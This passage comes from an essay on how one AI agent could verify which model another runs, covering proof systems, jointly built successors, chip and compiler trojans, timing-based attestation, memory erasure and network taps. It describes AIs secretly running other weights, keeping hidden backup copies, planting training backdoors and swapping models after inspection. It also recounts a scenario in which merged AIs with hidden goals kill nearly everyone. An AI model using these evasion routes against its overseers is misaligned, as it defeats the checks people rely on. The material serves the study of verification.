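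Practical systems give up this strength for convenience. A sends B a hash of the billions of intermediate values instead of the values themselves, and the hash binds A only if A can't find other values with the same hash. Most systems also use the Fiat–Shamir transform, which replaces B's random numbers with hashes of everything A has sent so far. A can then make the whole proof alone, and anyone can check it years later.

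The drawback is that soundness now rests on assumptions about the hash function, and A can retry in private. Solberg estimates the error of Sable's interactive protocol at 2^-103 per attempt, so a prover that makes 2^64 attempts would get a false proof accepted with a probability of at most about 2^-39. The estimate assumes the hash function's outputs are truly random.

In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov attacked a standard proof system based on GKR and Fiat–Shamir. For any hash function the system might use, they could construct a computation for which it accepts a false result. The computation evaluates the hash function itself, so it can compute the challenges in advance. They could also rewrite any ordinary program so that it still does the same thing, but the system accepts a proof of whatever false output they choose.

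This attack requires the attacker to choose the computation, which limits the danger when everyone uses a well-known model, but here A chose W. Hiding a hash function in a standard network's weights in a way that serves the attack is probably hard, though B would have trouble ruling out that an opponent as capable as A had done it.

B can avoid the attack by sending its own random numbers, since it doesn't need to convince strangers. A Sable proof uses about a million random challenges, so if each one needed its own round trip of 50 milliseconds, the exchange would last 14 hours. Between two machines in the same building, with round trips of a tenth of a millisecond, it would last less than two minutes.

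Hashes present a similar choice, because nobody has proved that the hash functions in use are secure. People trust them because years of attempts to break them have failed. Two events in 2026 make that kind of evidence look weaker. *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) discusses attacks that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model found on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on weakened versions of AES, the most widely used cipher.

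Then, in October, an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, takes exponential time to solve. Computer scientists had relied on it for about 25 years. Fortnow, one of the inventors of sum-check, described the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The proof systems above rely on different assumptions, about particular hash functions. But B, whose opponent is an AI, now has a clear example of an AI refuting a trusted assumption that had survived decades of human effort.

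If A has a secret context, B can't avoid such assumptions completely, because no commitment is both impossible to change and impossible to read for an opponent with unlimited computing power. A and B have to choose whether a breakthrough would let A change its context after the fact or let B read it. B should insist on the type of commitment that A could never change, even after a breakthrough. A can probably accept the risk of B reading the context if the secret is a bargaining position that loses its value once both sides have signed, but probably not if it is the location of A's forces.

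## Could two AIs build and watch over the machine together?

A cryptographic proof doesn't show which machine did the work, and B can't rely much on a signed report from a chip if A can open the server in private. Both problems arise because A set up its machines where B couldn't see them. Tim Freeman, who wrote on SL4, an early mailing list about advanced AI, suggested a drastic solution in which A agrees to be replaced by a new machine that A and B both watch being built.

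Applied to neural networks, the procedure has four steps:

1. A tells B which weights, W, and which surrounding code it runs.
2. A and B agree on a manufacturing process that both can observe throughout.
3. The process produces a machine, A′, and both observe that it runs W with the agreed code.
4. A gives all its resources to A′ and shuts down.

If A also wants proof about B, B goes through the same steps.

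The procedure doesn't depend on what A was running before. If A had been running other weights, V, then V would be handing everything it owns to W, presumably against V's goals. So Freeman's procedure makes the claim "A runs W" true rather than proving it was already true. Step 3 would establish the machine claim from B's own observations, without a chip maker's signature. Step 4 is meant to establish sole control, but it fails if A keeps a copy of itself somewhere, which a later section discusses.

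### One successor for both

A and B could also build a single machine to replace them both. *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) draws a comparison between two AIs that want to cooperate and two companies that do. The companies can trade, which involves bargaining, enforcing contracts and missing some good deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. Or they can merge, which avoids some of these problems but leaves the owners with managers who have interests of their own.

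Dai argued that AIs wouldn't have the problem with managers, because they could choose the merged AI's goals and check them once, while building it. The merged AI would maximise a weighted average of the two AIs' utility functions, which assign a number to how much each AI values each outcome. Dai thought checking a new AI during construction would be much easier than proving what code an existing one runs.

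On this view, a society of AIs might merge voluntarily until only one was left. Minds that can't merge but can modify themselves could adopt a common goal instead, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify the change. But Dai noticed that this process could get stuck when only two groups remain, as with A and B, because nobody is left to be the third party. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, a later essay, still treats merging as a likely reason AIs will coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than people do.

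The weighted average has its own problem. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, pointed out that two rational AIs may be unwilling to merge into an AI that is rational by the standard definition, but willing to merge into one that isn't.

A disputed region shows how this can happen. Suppose each AI values land in proportion to its area, and A gets a share x. A successor that puts weight w on A's utility maximises

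w × x + (1 − w) × (1 − x).

If w is more than 1/2, the best choice is x = 1, which gives A everything. If w is less than 1/2, B gets everything. At exactly 1/2, every division scores the same. So no weight makes the successor prefer an even split, which may be the only division that both would accept. A and B could toss a coin to set the weights, or write the even split into the program as a separate rule.

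A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows how to write a chosen utility function into a neural network's weights or read one from them. A and B would have to train a new network and test it, and watching the construction would show them only which network the machine runs, not what its utility function is. Training also gives each side a chance to cheat. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed in 2022 that, for some simple kinds of network, whoever does the training can plant a backdoor that no feasible inspection of the weights will find. The backdoor is hidden in the random numbers used for training. A and B could block this method by choosing those numbers jointly and each re-running the training, but either could still propose training data chosen for a hidden purpose.

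### Who hands over first?

If AI A hands its factories and drones to their joint successor and AI B then keeps its own, A may have given up its defences for nothing. So each has a reason not to go first. Agreeing to transfer at the same time doesn't help, because either can still hold back.

A and B can remove most of this risk by programming J to carry out the agreement only if both transfer their resources. If only one does, J uses those resources exactly as the AI that transferred them would have.

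In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, if A and B both transfer, J plays both sides and cooperates, so each gets 3. If only A transfers, J plays A's side and defects, so B gets at most 1 and gains nothing by holding back. A is no worse off than with no deal. The same design works for any agreement that gives each side, on average, at least as much as it could guarantee itself alone, including a lottery between outcomes. Two AIs that could read each other's true code could enforce the same set of agreements, so in theory merging and code-reading are equally powerful.

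A and B can also rebuild themselves separately. Each new version behaves just like the old one until it has confirmed that the other side has completed the procedure too.

The fallback is awkward in practice because J would have to contain a description of what A would do if the deal collapsed. B reads J's code, so it might learn A's war plans. It would be simpler for J to return A's resources to A, but then A has to stay switched on until B's transfer is complete.

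J also has to recognise when a transfer is complete. Suppose B hands over 1,000 drones that it can still secretly control with an old key, and J counts them as transferred and starts to cooperate. To prevent this, B would have to show that every bank, factory and soldier that used to take B's orders now takes orders only from J. Some assets may not be transferable, such as a right that another state granted to B personally.

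A and B could take turns handing over 1% of their resources, each stopping as soon as the other misses a turn. This limits the loss from an open refusal to about 1%. It does little to stop B from hiding resources, because B can make every transfer on time without disclosing everything it has.

### Checking the software

The people who first discussed these schemes explicitly assumed that the technology to build the machine existed, then asked what AIs could agree on. That is a fair question, but B also has to know what to watch while the machine is built.

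Software is probably the easier half, because A and B can both read the source code. But a program called a compiler has to translate that code into machine instructions before a machine can run it. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how a compiler could add code that isn't in the source. When his compiler compiled the program that checks passwords at login, it added a secret password. When it compiled a new version of itself, it added the code for both tricks. Thompson could then delete that code from the compiler's source. Anyone who read the source would find nothing wrong, but each new compiler made with the old one would still contain both tricks.

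Wheeler worked out a defence in the 2000s. Suppose A supplies a compiler, c, and its source code, s. B takes an unrelated compiler, t, and does the following:

1. B compiles s with t. The result, c1, should behave like c, although its bytes will differ because t translates differently.
2. B compiles s with c1, which gives c2.
3. B compares c2 with c.

If c is an honest translation of s that was itself compiled with c, then c1 and c do the same thing to the same input, so c2 and c should match byte for byte. A hidden trick in c would make them differ unless t contains a matching trick, which B can guard against by writing t itself in private. The test also requires a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input, which takes some care to arrange. Programmers have also built a complete set of software tools starting from a 357-byte program, short enough for A and B to check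 every byte by hand.

### Trojans in silicon

Nothing as easy exists for chips. NVIDIA's H100 has about 80 billion transistors, and making one takes a modern factory months and many hundreds of steps. The machines that print the circuits each have over 100,000 parts and contain chips themselves. If B suspects those machines as well, it has to watch someone build them too.

An inspector who photographs the finished chip can still miss sabotage. Transistors rely on small amounts of impurities, called dopants, to give regions of the silicon different electrical properties. In 2013 Becker, Regazzoni, Paar and Burleson showed that changing only the dopants can fix the output of part of a circuit at 0 or 1. The change adds no transistors or wires, so the chip looks normal in ordinary images of its layers.

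They applied the idea to the design of a random number generator in Intel processors. The generator should start from 128 unpredictable bits, but their version could cut this to, for example, 32. The output still passed the standard statistical tests for randomness, and the chip passed its built-in self-test.

If A′ draws its signing key from such a generator, with 32 unpredictable bits, there are about 4.3 billion possible keys. With 1,000 processor cores that each try 100,000 keys a second, A can find the right one in less than a minute and then sign letters written by V. A and B can prevent this attack if each secretly feeds its own random number into the key, so that neither can guess the combination, and if the circuit that combines the numbers has not been sabotaged.

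Better microscopes help. In 2014 Sugawara and colleagues showed that electron microscopes can reveal changed dopants. In 2023 Puschner and colleagues took electron-microscope images of four chips, made with 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes, and compared them with design files in which they had altered 40 places. They found 37 of the differences. The three they missed were all in the 28-nanometre chip, the newest of the four, and current AI chips are several generations beyond that.

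Inspecting a chip this closely also destroys it, so B can't inspect the chip that will run W. Instead, A and B could make 100 chips, choose one at random for A′ and take the other 99 apart. If A has tampered with one chip, it succeeds only if that chip is chosen, which has a 1% chance. If A has tampered with two, the chance that one of them is chosen is 2%, but the inspectors must then miss the other. If they catch 92.5% of changes, as in the 2023 test, A's chance of success falls to 0.15%. For a server with eight chips, the chance that a single bad chip is chosen rises to 8%, and A and B would have to make 800 chips to bring it back to 1%.

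The calculation assumes that the inspectors miss changes only by chance. If A knows of a change that their microscopes can't show, it can put that change into the design, and all 800 chips will have it and none will look suspicious.

The work is also slow. An H100 chip has an area of 814 square millimetres. At 5 nanometres per pixel, an image of one layer has about 33 trillion pixels, and a microscope recording 100 million pixels a second would take nearly four days to capture it. One microscope would need about a year to image a single layer of 99 chips. Two wealthy AIs could buy more microscopes, so the slowness makes the work expensive but doesn't rule it out.

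Using old chips would also limit what B has to watch. A chip made ten years before A existed can't contain a trojan that A designed, although its maker or a government could have planted one for other reasons. A and B could buy used chips from many sellers and pick some at random. B would still have to replace all the firmware, which A could have changed recently, and make sure that A hadn't supplied the sellers.

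### Loading W and keeping watch

Once both sides accept the chips, loading W is fairly simple. Each side brings its own copy, and the new machine hashes what it reads and compares the result with H(W). Both sides must also watch everything attached to the chips. The memory modules, network cards and power supplies all contain small processors, and the 2025 attacks on trusted hardware worked through the connection between processor and memory. An extra circuit on that connection could replace W after the hash check.

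Nobody may be alone with the machine. If A has ten private minutes with it after the last inspection, the inspection loses most of its value. Someone also has to guard the machine after construction, which is easier with the joint successor, J, because A and B have both shut down and neither is left to attack it. In Freeman's original version, A′ keeps running in a building it controls and could alter itself the next day. B would need its own sensors around A′ for as long as it cared about the answer, and A′ would object if those sensors could pick up its secrets.

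### What arms inspectors have managed

Nuclear powers have worked on a similar problem for decades. An inspector wants to know that an object is a real warhead before its owner is credited with dismantling it, but the owner can't let the inspector see how the warhead works. A measuring instrument supplied by the owner might be rigged to show a false result, while one supplied by the inspector might record secrets.

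The usual proposal is an information barrier. The instrument sits in a closed box, takes a detailed measurement of the warhead's radiation, compares it with agreed limits and shows only a green or a red light. Both sides must trust the box, so they have to design it together, which is joint construction on a small scale. They can make several identical boxes and let the inspector pick one at random for the measurement and take another home to take apart. A box that has measured a warhead never leaves the site.

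Barriers of this kind have worked in demonstrations. In 2000, at Los Alamos, American scientists showed Russian visitors a barrier that measured a real component of a US weapon. Britain and Norway began developing one together in 2007 and tried out the procedures in exercises with stand-in objects. But no treaty has yet used a barrier to confirm that a warhead is real. The 2010 New START treaty between the United States and Russia did let inspectors use neutron detectors for an easier job, confirming that an object declared non-nuclear was non-nuclear. That measurement reveals no secrets if the declaration is true.

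In 2014, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a test that needs no barrier because the instrument never contains the secret. It compares a suspect warhead with one that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps because the inspector chose it at random from a deployed missile. A neutron beam passes through the warhead to a grid of detectors behind it.

Before the test, the owner secretly loads each detector with a count. Suppose a genuine warhead lets an average of 300 neutrons through to one detector, and the agreed total is 1,000. The owner loads that detector with 700. If the warhead is genuine, every detector ends up near 1,000, whatever the warhead looks like inside. The random variation is also the same everywhere, because the owner loads the detectors by a random process with the same statistics as the beam. The inspector sees roughly equal counts and learns only that the objects match.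 If someone has removed material so that 450 neutrons get through, the detector shows about 1,150, which is well outside the normal variation of about 32 around 1,000.

The owner could try to make a fake warhead look genuine by loading false counts into the detectors. To prevent this, the owner prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which set goes behind the accepted warhead and which behind the suspect one. A set loaded for the fake gives the wrong total behind the accepted warhead, so an owner who cheats has a 1/2 chance of being caught in each round. The chance of escaping detection for ten rounds is about one in a thousand.

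In 2016 Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and d'Errico tested the method in a laboratory and used it to tell apart different arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes. It remains experimental, and no inspector has used it on a warhead.

The detectors in this test were deliberately non-electronic, so neither side has to worry about trojans in a chip. They contain droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. Kütt and Glaser did use electronics in their 2019 radiation instrument, but they built it around the 6502, a processor from 1975 used in early home computers. Its age makes it unlikely that anyone planted a trojan in it to cheat at warhead inspections. It has about 3,500 transistors, which are large enough to see under an ordinary microscope, and enthusiasts have mapped its whole circuit.

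A and B can't fully follow this example, because W needs a powerful computer. A 6502 takes very roughly 150 microseconds to multiply two 8-bit numbers, so even with unlimited memory it would need about eight weeks to produce one token with a network of 32 billion weights. Chips from the 90-nanometre generation, in which inspectors found every change, would be a more realistic compromise, though they have only about a hundredth of an H100's transistor density. The warhead test doesn't transfer directly either, because neutrons that would reveal a missing lump of plutonium wouldn't reveal a few changed dopants in a chip.

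### A sealed server between two companies

Software companies have a milder version of the inspectors' problem. A car maker wants to know that a supplier's program has passed certain checks, but the supplier won't show its source code. In *Verification Across Intellectual Property Boundaries*, Chaki, Schallhart and Veith propose a server that both sides control in different ways. They call it an amanat, after the noble hostages whom one party once gave another to guarantee a contract.

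The customer chooses the checking software and gives the server a secret signing key. The supplier feeds in the source code. The server runs the checks, compiles the program and signs a certificate that the verdict and the program came from the same source. The server never goes back to the customer, and every message it sends passes through the supplier's filter, where the supplier can read, delay or block it.

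Signatures contain random bits, which the server could use to leak pieces of the source code. The server therefore has to fix those bits before it sees the code, and the supplier can check that it did. Chaki and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the protocol keeps the source secret and the supplier can't forge a certificate.

This division of control would suit the kind of audit of A's private memory that Imamura's design allows. B would choose the auditing software, and A would control every wire leading out of the machine. Chaki and colleagues rejected zero-knowledge proofs as impractical for their problem. The proof systems of 2026 are practical for running neural networks, but the sealed server would still be far cheaper for a long audit.

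The cryptographic proofs also assume that the supplier can't open the server or watch it closely. Chaki and colleagues suggest keeping the server at a third party's site, or at the supplier's own site in a sealed box. They consider the sealed box practical for businesses because the customer can check the seal before using the program, so the supplier has no commercial reason to break it. B could check the seal too before acting on A's letters. But A may be able to forge a seal that no car supplier could, and has much more to gain from doing so. If A and B built the server together, B would at least know that A hadn't prepared it in advance.

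### The joint successor in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, includes a merger of this kind. In the ending where humans lose control, the leading American and Chinese AIs secretly have goals their makers didn't intend. They negotiate a peace treaty for their governments and design a common successor, Consensus-1, supposedly to enforce the treaty. The two countries gradually replace their chips with tamper-evident ones that can run only Consensus-1, and each checks that the other is doing the same. Consensus-1 actually pursues a compromise between the two AIs' goals, and it later kills nearly everyone.

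Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has questioned this ending, mostly because he doubts that Consensus-1 could overpower everyone else if other countries had strong defences and local security forces that it didn't control. His critics reply that it would command the combined robot armies of the United States and China. Neither side disputes that the two AIs could build a successor they both trust.

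In the scenario, the transfer happens in visible, parallel steps, much as in the early proposals. The scenario is less detailed about how the AIs would trust the chips. By then, automated factories under each AI's influence are producing chips in enormous numbers, so each side could easily plant a trojan in the ones it makes. Each would need to randomly sample chips from the other's factories and dissect them with microscopes it had built itself. The human inspectors are worse off, because they depend on the same two AIs to tell them what the chips do.

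## Can a verifier check a machine it did not build, using only its own equipment?

Joint construction is slow, and A already owns working machines. B would much rather connect its own test equipment to one of them and find out what the machine runs. Attestation allows a similar check, but it relies on a secret key inside A's chip and on the chip maker's signature. Several other methods need neither, and most of them rely on physical limits to how fast a machine can compute and how much data it can store.

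### Answering before the deadline

In 2004 Seshadri, Perrig, van Doorn and Khosla published SWATT, a method for checking the memory of small devices such as sensors. Pioneer, from 2005, does a similar job for PC processors. The basic procedure is this:

1. B finds out exactly what hardware the machine has and how long that hardware takes to run a particular checksum program.
2. B sends a fresh random number and starts a clock.
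3. The machine runs the program, which reads memory in an order that depends on the random number and mixes each value into a running total.
4. B computes the correct total from what the memory should contain. It accepts if the machine's answer is right and arrives on time.

Suppose A has overwritten part of the memory with its own code. To get the right total, A has to keep a copy of the original contents and redirect any read of the overwritten part to that copy. A can't predict which reads those will be, so it has to check every one, and over millions of reads the delay adds up. The test works only if the checksum program is already as fast as possible. Otherwise A could write a faster one and use the time saved for the redirection.

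SWATT checks the device's whole program memory, while Pioneer checks only a small program, which then hashes a larger one and starts it. Pioneer's approach suits B better, because once B knows a small loader is intact, the loader can hash W and run it.

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method to NVIDIA's A100, a GPU from 2020. The checksum occupies the whole chip for 494.1 milliseconds on average. The paper sets the time limit at 496.4 milliseconds, which honest runs should exceed about 0.5% of the time. With one useless instruction added to a 428-instruction loop, the fastest run took 496.6 milliseconds, just over the limit.

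But the timed version left out a defence. In the full design, the checksum program rewrites parts of its own code as it runs, to stop an attacker from running an altered program on data from an intact copy. With this defence on, the GPU reached only 75% of its peak speed, leaving idle time that an attacker could use. A longer version returned to full speed, but the verifier then needed between 8 and 39 minutes to compute the expected answer.

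The timing also depends on B knowing the GPU's clock speed. The extra instruction added 3.6 milliseconds, and a clock running 1% faster would save 4.9. A could hide the instruction by cooling its chip and raising the clock slightly.

A could also pass the challenge to a faster chip. A GPU that is 10% faster finishes 45 milliseconds early, which is enough time for a signal to travel 4,500 kilometres through optical fibre and back. Ivanov and colleagues suggest making the test so short that network delays would reveal a distant chip, but a chip in the next room would add only microseconds. When one server has several GPUs, they suggest checking the fastest first and keeping each one under control while checking the rest. Their own verifier runs in an Intel SGX enclave on the prover's machine, so B would again have to trust the chip maker. To avoid this, B would need to replace the enclave with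 its own device.

### Attacks on the early versions

Francillon (2010), in *On the Difficulty of Software-Based Attestation of Embedded Devices*, described two general attacks and tried them on ordinary wireless sensors. One compresses the device's genuine program to make room for hostile code, then decompresses the program when the checksum needs it. The other builds hostile code from fragments of the genuine program, so that code can leave the checked memory before the test and return afterwards. Francillon also broke SWATT. Perrig and van Doorn, two of SWATT's designers, published a rebuttal the same year.

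Gligor and Woo (2019), in *Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally*, list further weaknesses. Verifiers usually allow timing slack of 0.2% to 2.6% of the total, and an attacker can use that time to corrupt the memory. Hostile code can also set an interrupt, a kind of alarm inside the processor, to go off just after the machine sends a correct answer and return control to the attacker.

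### A checksum that nobody can speed up

Gligor and Woo wanted a test that would hold against an attacker with unlimited computing power. This should appeal to B, since an AI that can break ciphers gains nothing from it. Their checksum treats the memory as one enormous polynomial:

H = (v₀ ⊕ s₀) + (v₁ ⊕ s₁)x + (v₂ ⊕ s₂)x² + … (mod p)

Here v₀, v₁ and so on are the words in memory, x is a random number from the verifier, and p is a large prime. The masks s₀, s₁ and so on come from enough further random numbers to fill all the processor's general registers. The operation ⊕ flips the bits of v wherever s has a 1.

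The standard way to evaluate a polynomial is Horner's rule, which rewrites 3 + 5x + 2x² as (2x + 5)x + 3, so each coefficient takes one multiplication and one addition. The paper proves that, on a detailed model of an ordinary processor, no program can produce H in less time or with less memory than the Horner program, except with probability at most 3/p. For a machine with 32-bit words, that is about one in 700 million. If A leaves any code of its own in memory, it must either give a wrong answer or exceed the time or memory limit.

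To run the check, B needs exact specifications of the processor and of every controller in the machine, including those in the disks and network cards. It also has to attach its own device directly to the system bus, the machine's main internal connection, and bring a source of true random numbers. All the components must run the test at the same time and finish almost together, because otherwise one could do another's work or reinfect a component that had already passed. The procedure also has to clear or disable the caches, since an attacker who fills them beforehand gains time. All of this happens before the operating system starts. For a machine with 16 such components, the probability that hostile code survives is below 2^-23 for one test and below 2^-46 for two.

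On a small 1 GHz ARM computer with 512 megabytes of memory, the test takes about 700 seconds. At that speed, 80 gigabytes would take 29 hours. A GPU should be much faster. Gligor and Woo had little reason to cover GPUs, because cutting the power erases hostile code in a GPU. B has to test the GPU because W runs there, but NVIDIA publishes too little about its chips' instructions for anyone to write the exact specification. A later system, *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025), uses similar polynomials to confirm that an ARM machine has returned to a trusted snapshot of its memory. It detected a hostile payload of a single instruction nearly every time, but it too has only an ARM prototype.

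The main obstacle for B is that the hardware may not match its specifications. Gligor and Woo assumed that a remote attacker had infected the owner's computer, so the hardware would still be what the manual describes. Here A owns the hardware and can solder in a memory chip that no specification mentions. The checksum wouldn't cover that chip, so A could keep V there until the test was over.

If the hardware matches its description, timing supports the machine claim at the moment of the test, and the loader can then start W without a gap. This method doesn't scale easily to thousands of chips. B would need a device inside every server and would have to test all the servers at once or cut the connections between them, since any untested server could help the others.

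### Filling the memory

B might not need to know what a machine held before if it could erase the machine and load W itself. In 2010 Perito and Tsudik proposed a way for a device to prove that it has erased its memory, again intended for small embedded devices. B sends random data that exactly fills the memory. The machine uses the last few bytes as a key to compute a short code over all the data, then returns the code. Because the key arrives last, the machine can't process the data as it comes in and then discard it, and random data can't be compressed. A machine that returns the right code must therefore have stored all the data, which leaves no room for V.

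For one accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory and a link of 100 gigabits per second, sending the data takes

80 × 8 / 100 = 6.4 seconds.

Filling a whole server takes longer, about 44 minutes for NVIDIA's DGX H100, which has eight such GPUs, 2 terabytes of ordinary memory and about 30 terabytes of flash storage. Filling a thousand of these servers would take a month over a single link, or 44 minutes if B had a thousand links.

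B also has to fill the memory and storage that are easy to overlook. The adapter described in the first section, with 262,144 weights, takes up half a megabyte, so it would fit in an H100's largest cache, which holds 50 megabytes. Flash drives keep spare capacity that they don't report, often 7% or more. On 30 terabytes that is about 2 terabytes, enough for some thirty copies of a network with 32 billion weights, so it would be simplest to remove the drives.

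The more serious problem is storage outside the machine. As the random data arrives, A can forward it to a disk in another building and keep V where it is. A computer there computes the code and sends it back. Eighty gigabytes of disk space costs a few dollars. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) notes that the literature commonly assumes the prover gets no outside help during the test.

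*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) replaces that assumption with a weaker one, that communication with the helper is relatively slow. This is reasonable for a sensor in a field if its helper is far away. In a data centre, the helper could be in the same rack, on a link as fast as B's own, so B would have to unplug every cable except its own and put the machine in a room that blocks radio signals. B would still have to look for hidden memory chips.

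Like Freeman's procedure in the previous section, erasure makes the machine claim true but does not show that it was true before. It is probably the most practical of the methods that need no trusted key for a handful of servers, because the arithmetic is simple and B can see for itself that the machines are isolated. A would have to let B's equipment wipe its machines, and B would have to stay until W was running.

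### A slow chip that checks a fast one

B may be unable to make a fast chip that it trusts, but it can probably make a slow one. In 2016 Wahby, Howald, Garg, shelat and Walfish asked whether a slow trusted chip could check the work of a fast untrusted one, and called the combination "verifiable ASICs" (an ASIC is a chip designed for one task). The fast chip does the computation and produces a proof, using a version of the GKR protocol. The slow chip checks the proof.

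Zebra paired a slow, trusted chip with a fast, untrusted one. The trusted chip had 350-nanometre features, a technology of the mid-1990s, and the untrusted chip had 7-nanometre features, a technology roughly twenty years newer. Zebra had to meet a harsher test than proof systems usually face. The two chips together had to cost less to run than the slow chip doing the whole job alone, since otherwise the fast one would be pointless. In simulations on two kinds of arithmetic common in cryptography, Zebra matched the slow chip working alone and beat it by a small factor on the larger problems.

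Even this modest gain required the fast chip to be more than a decade ahead of the slow one, and the computation to be large and regular, with many similar operations side by side. The accounting also left out some work that the verifier does in advance. The accounting for Giraffe, a follow-up system from 2017, included that work and still showed a gain when the task consisted of at least several dozen copies of the same computation.

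Neural networks are large and regular, and the idea looks much more promising with the proof systems of 2026 than it did with Zebra. Suppose B's trusted chip can do 100 million multiplications a second. It would need about 15 days to run Qwen2.5-32B over 4,096 tokens. One modern processor core can check Sable's proof for the same text in 19 seconds, so if B's chip is 200 times slower than that core, it needs about an hour. A's GPU makes the proof, which takes much more computation than checking it.

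The slow chip supports the output claim, as any proof does, but if the only cable out of A's machine runs through B's chip, the chip can also block every message that lacks a valid proof, including orders to drones. V could still run on the machine but couldn't send anything. A would have good reasons to refuse this arrangement. A chip that B built could also block A's orders in the middle of a war, and with thousands of GPUs behind the cable, proving every output would multiply A's computing bill by about 50.

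### Taps on the cables

States that want to verify a treaty on AI face B's problem on the scale of whole data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into parts that correspond fairly well to B's three claims. Inspectors must verify that declared models produced the declared outputs, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. Three of the six verification layers the report describes depend on people (whistleblowers, staff interviews and spying). These three are the closest to being ready, but they may not help B, because A might have no human staff, and copies of A would have little reason to inform on it.

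Two of the technical layers use equipment outside the AI chips. Network taps record the traffic on a data centre's cables, and a small, jointly secured cluster re-runs samples of the recorded work. This equipment could be added to existing data centres.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed design for the taps. All traffic between the data centre and the outside passes through a gateway, which hashes the contents. To remove places where a message could be hidden, the gateway also evens out the timing of the packets and replaces freely chosen numbers in their headers with random ones that both sides generated together. B receives only the hashes. An optical splitter, a passive component that divides a beam of light, gives A an exact copy of everything B receives, so A can confirm that no secrets are leaking.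 Each side relies on some of the processors in the gateway, but no processor has to be trusted by both.

Later, B picks some of the hashes and A must send the matching data to the replay cluster. If A has misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of exposing it. A must store all the data until B can no longer ask for it, which adds up to about a petabyte a day for one busy link of 100 gigabits per second.

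The replay cluster can be small. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that reading a finished text takes between a tenth and a third of the chip time needed to write it, so 10 to 33 chips could re-run 1% of the output of a 10,000-chip data centre. A and B could plausibly build a cluster of that size together, whereas jointly building all 10,000 chips would be a huge undertaking. Taps and replay is the only approach here designed for very large installations. Cankaya and colleagues aim at 100,000 accelerators, and expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

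### What gets past the taps

The gateway is meant to keep V's results from leaving the data centre, though it does not stop A from running V there. If B replayed every output and each one matched exactly, nothing V computed could affect the world through those cables. But B would replay only a sample, and only after the messages had left, so a single order to attack could go undetected or be discovered too late.

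Users can also send instructions in by hiding them in prompts. Cankaya and colleagues place no limit on these hidden messages, since people can write whatever they like. They also leave physical monitoring of the building to others, so someone still has to look for an extra cable or a radio.

Network taps between servers could reveal more about the computation itself. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose combining these taps with commitments and cryptographic proofs to check how a company trained a model. They estimate that this would add about 2 to 10% to the cost of training and that a deployable proof of concept is about three years away, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. They list 13 unsolved problems, and the central one is working out exactly which network traffic a given computation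 should produce.

B faces a further difficulty because these taps can't observe traffic inside a server. Training a large model involves thousands of servers that constantly exchange data, but a network with 32 billion weights fits on one server. While that server writes A's letters, the taps between servers would have nothing to record.

A verifier can't rely on power meters instead. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines whether a trusted meter could reveal undeclared work, and notes that the operator controls the number formats, clock speeds and even the values being multiplied, all of which affect the energy each operation uses. A meter also can't confirm that the declared work is what ran, because V and W will use practically the same amount of electricity if they have the same architecture.

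Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every obstacle they identified, but they expect that states could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Nobody has yet shown how to confirm from a cluster's traffic that it ran only the declared work, or how to detect data that an operator has designed to fool a partial re-run. Suitable taps and tamper-proof server enclosures also need to be developed or found. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a related scheme is one to four years away. In that scheme, AI chips would run only with a signature showing that an approved program had examined their inputs and outputs. Because the signature would come from a TEE, the scheme would have the same weaknesses as attestation.

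Even a finished system might be too coarse for B's purposes, because Baker and colleagues set out to oversee work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months, the scale needed to train a leading model or serve it to the public. But V needs only one server for a few minutes to determine where A's drones should go.

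## What would stop an agent from running a second system or switching later?

Suppose B has wiped one of A's machines, loaded W and watched it start, so B is certain that this machine runs W. A can still deceive B. A can run V in another building and have it control A's money and drones while W conducts the talks. A can store an inactive copy of V on a disk, with a small program that starts it on a certain date or when a certain message arrives. Or A can load V onto the checked machine after B removes its equipment. Studying W wouldn't expose any of this, because W needn't contain any information about V.

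In an online discussion of how AGIs might verify one another, a commenter suggested that an AGI could let its counterpart read the code and weights on the devices it was communicating from. The commenter noted that this might not be enough, because the AGI on those devices could be a modified copy of a more powerful one. The counterpart might need to track all the copies, including offline ones set to start later. The commenter added that giving this access could be dangerous for an AGI with no copies elsewhere. Even an honest AGI therefore has a reason to hide a backup, so its counterpart couldn't treat a hidden copy as proof of bad faith.

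Such a copy doesn't need much hardware. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that an open model with 122 billion weights runs on two H100 GPUs, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour. The most capable models may need far more. But even a trillion weights, at one byte each, would fit in the GPU memory of two eight-GPU servers, and a copy that is switched off needs only disk space.

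### Between the check and the use

When A swaps W out after the inspection, it exploits what programmers call a "time of check to time of use" gap, in which an attacker changes something after a program checks it but before the program relies on it. The weight file that A could swap between two reads was a small example. Here the gap can last days, since B might check a machine on Monday and rely on it on Thursday.

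B can check repeatedly, but the timing matters. Suppose A replaces W with V for ten minutes. If B always checks on the hour, A can switch at five past and switch back in time. If B checks at random moments, once an hour on average, the probability that at least one check falls within those ten minutes is

1 − e^(−10/60) ≈ 15%.

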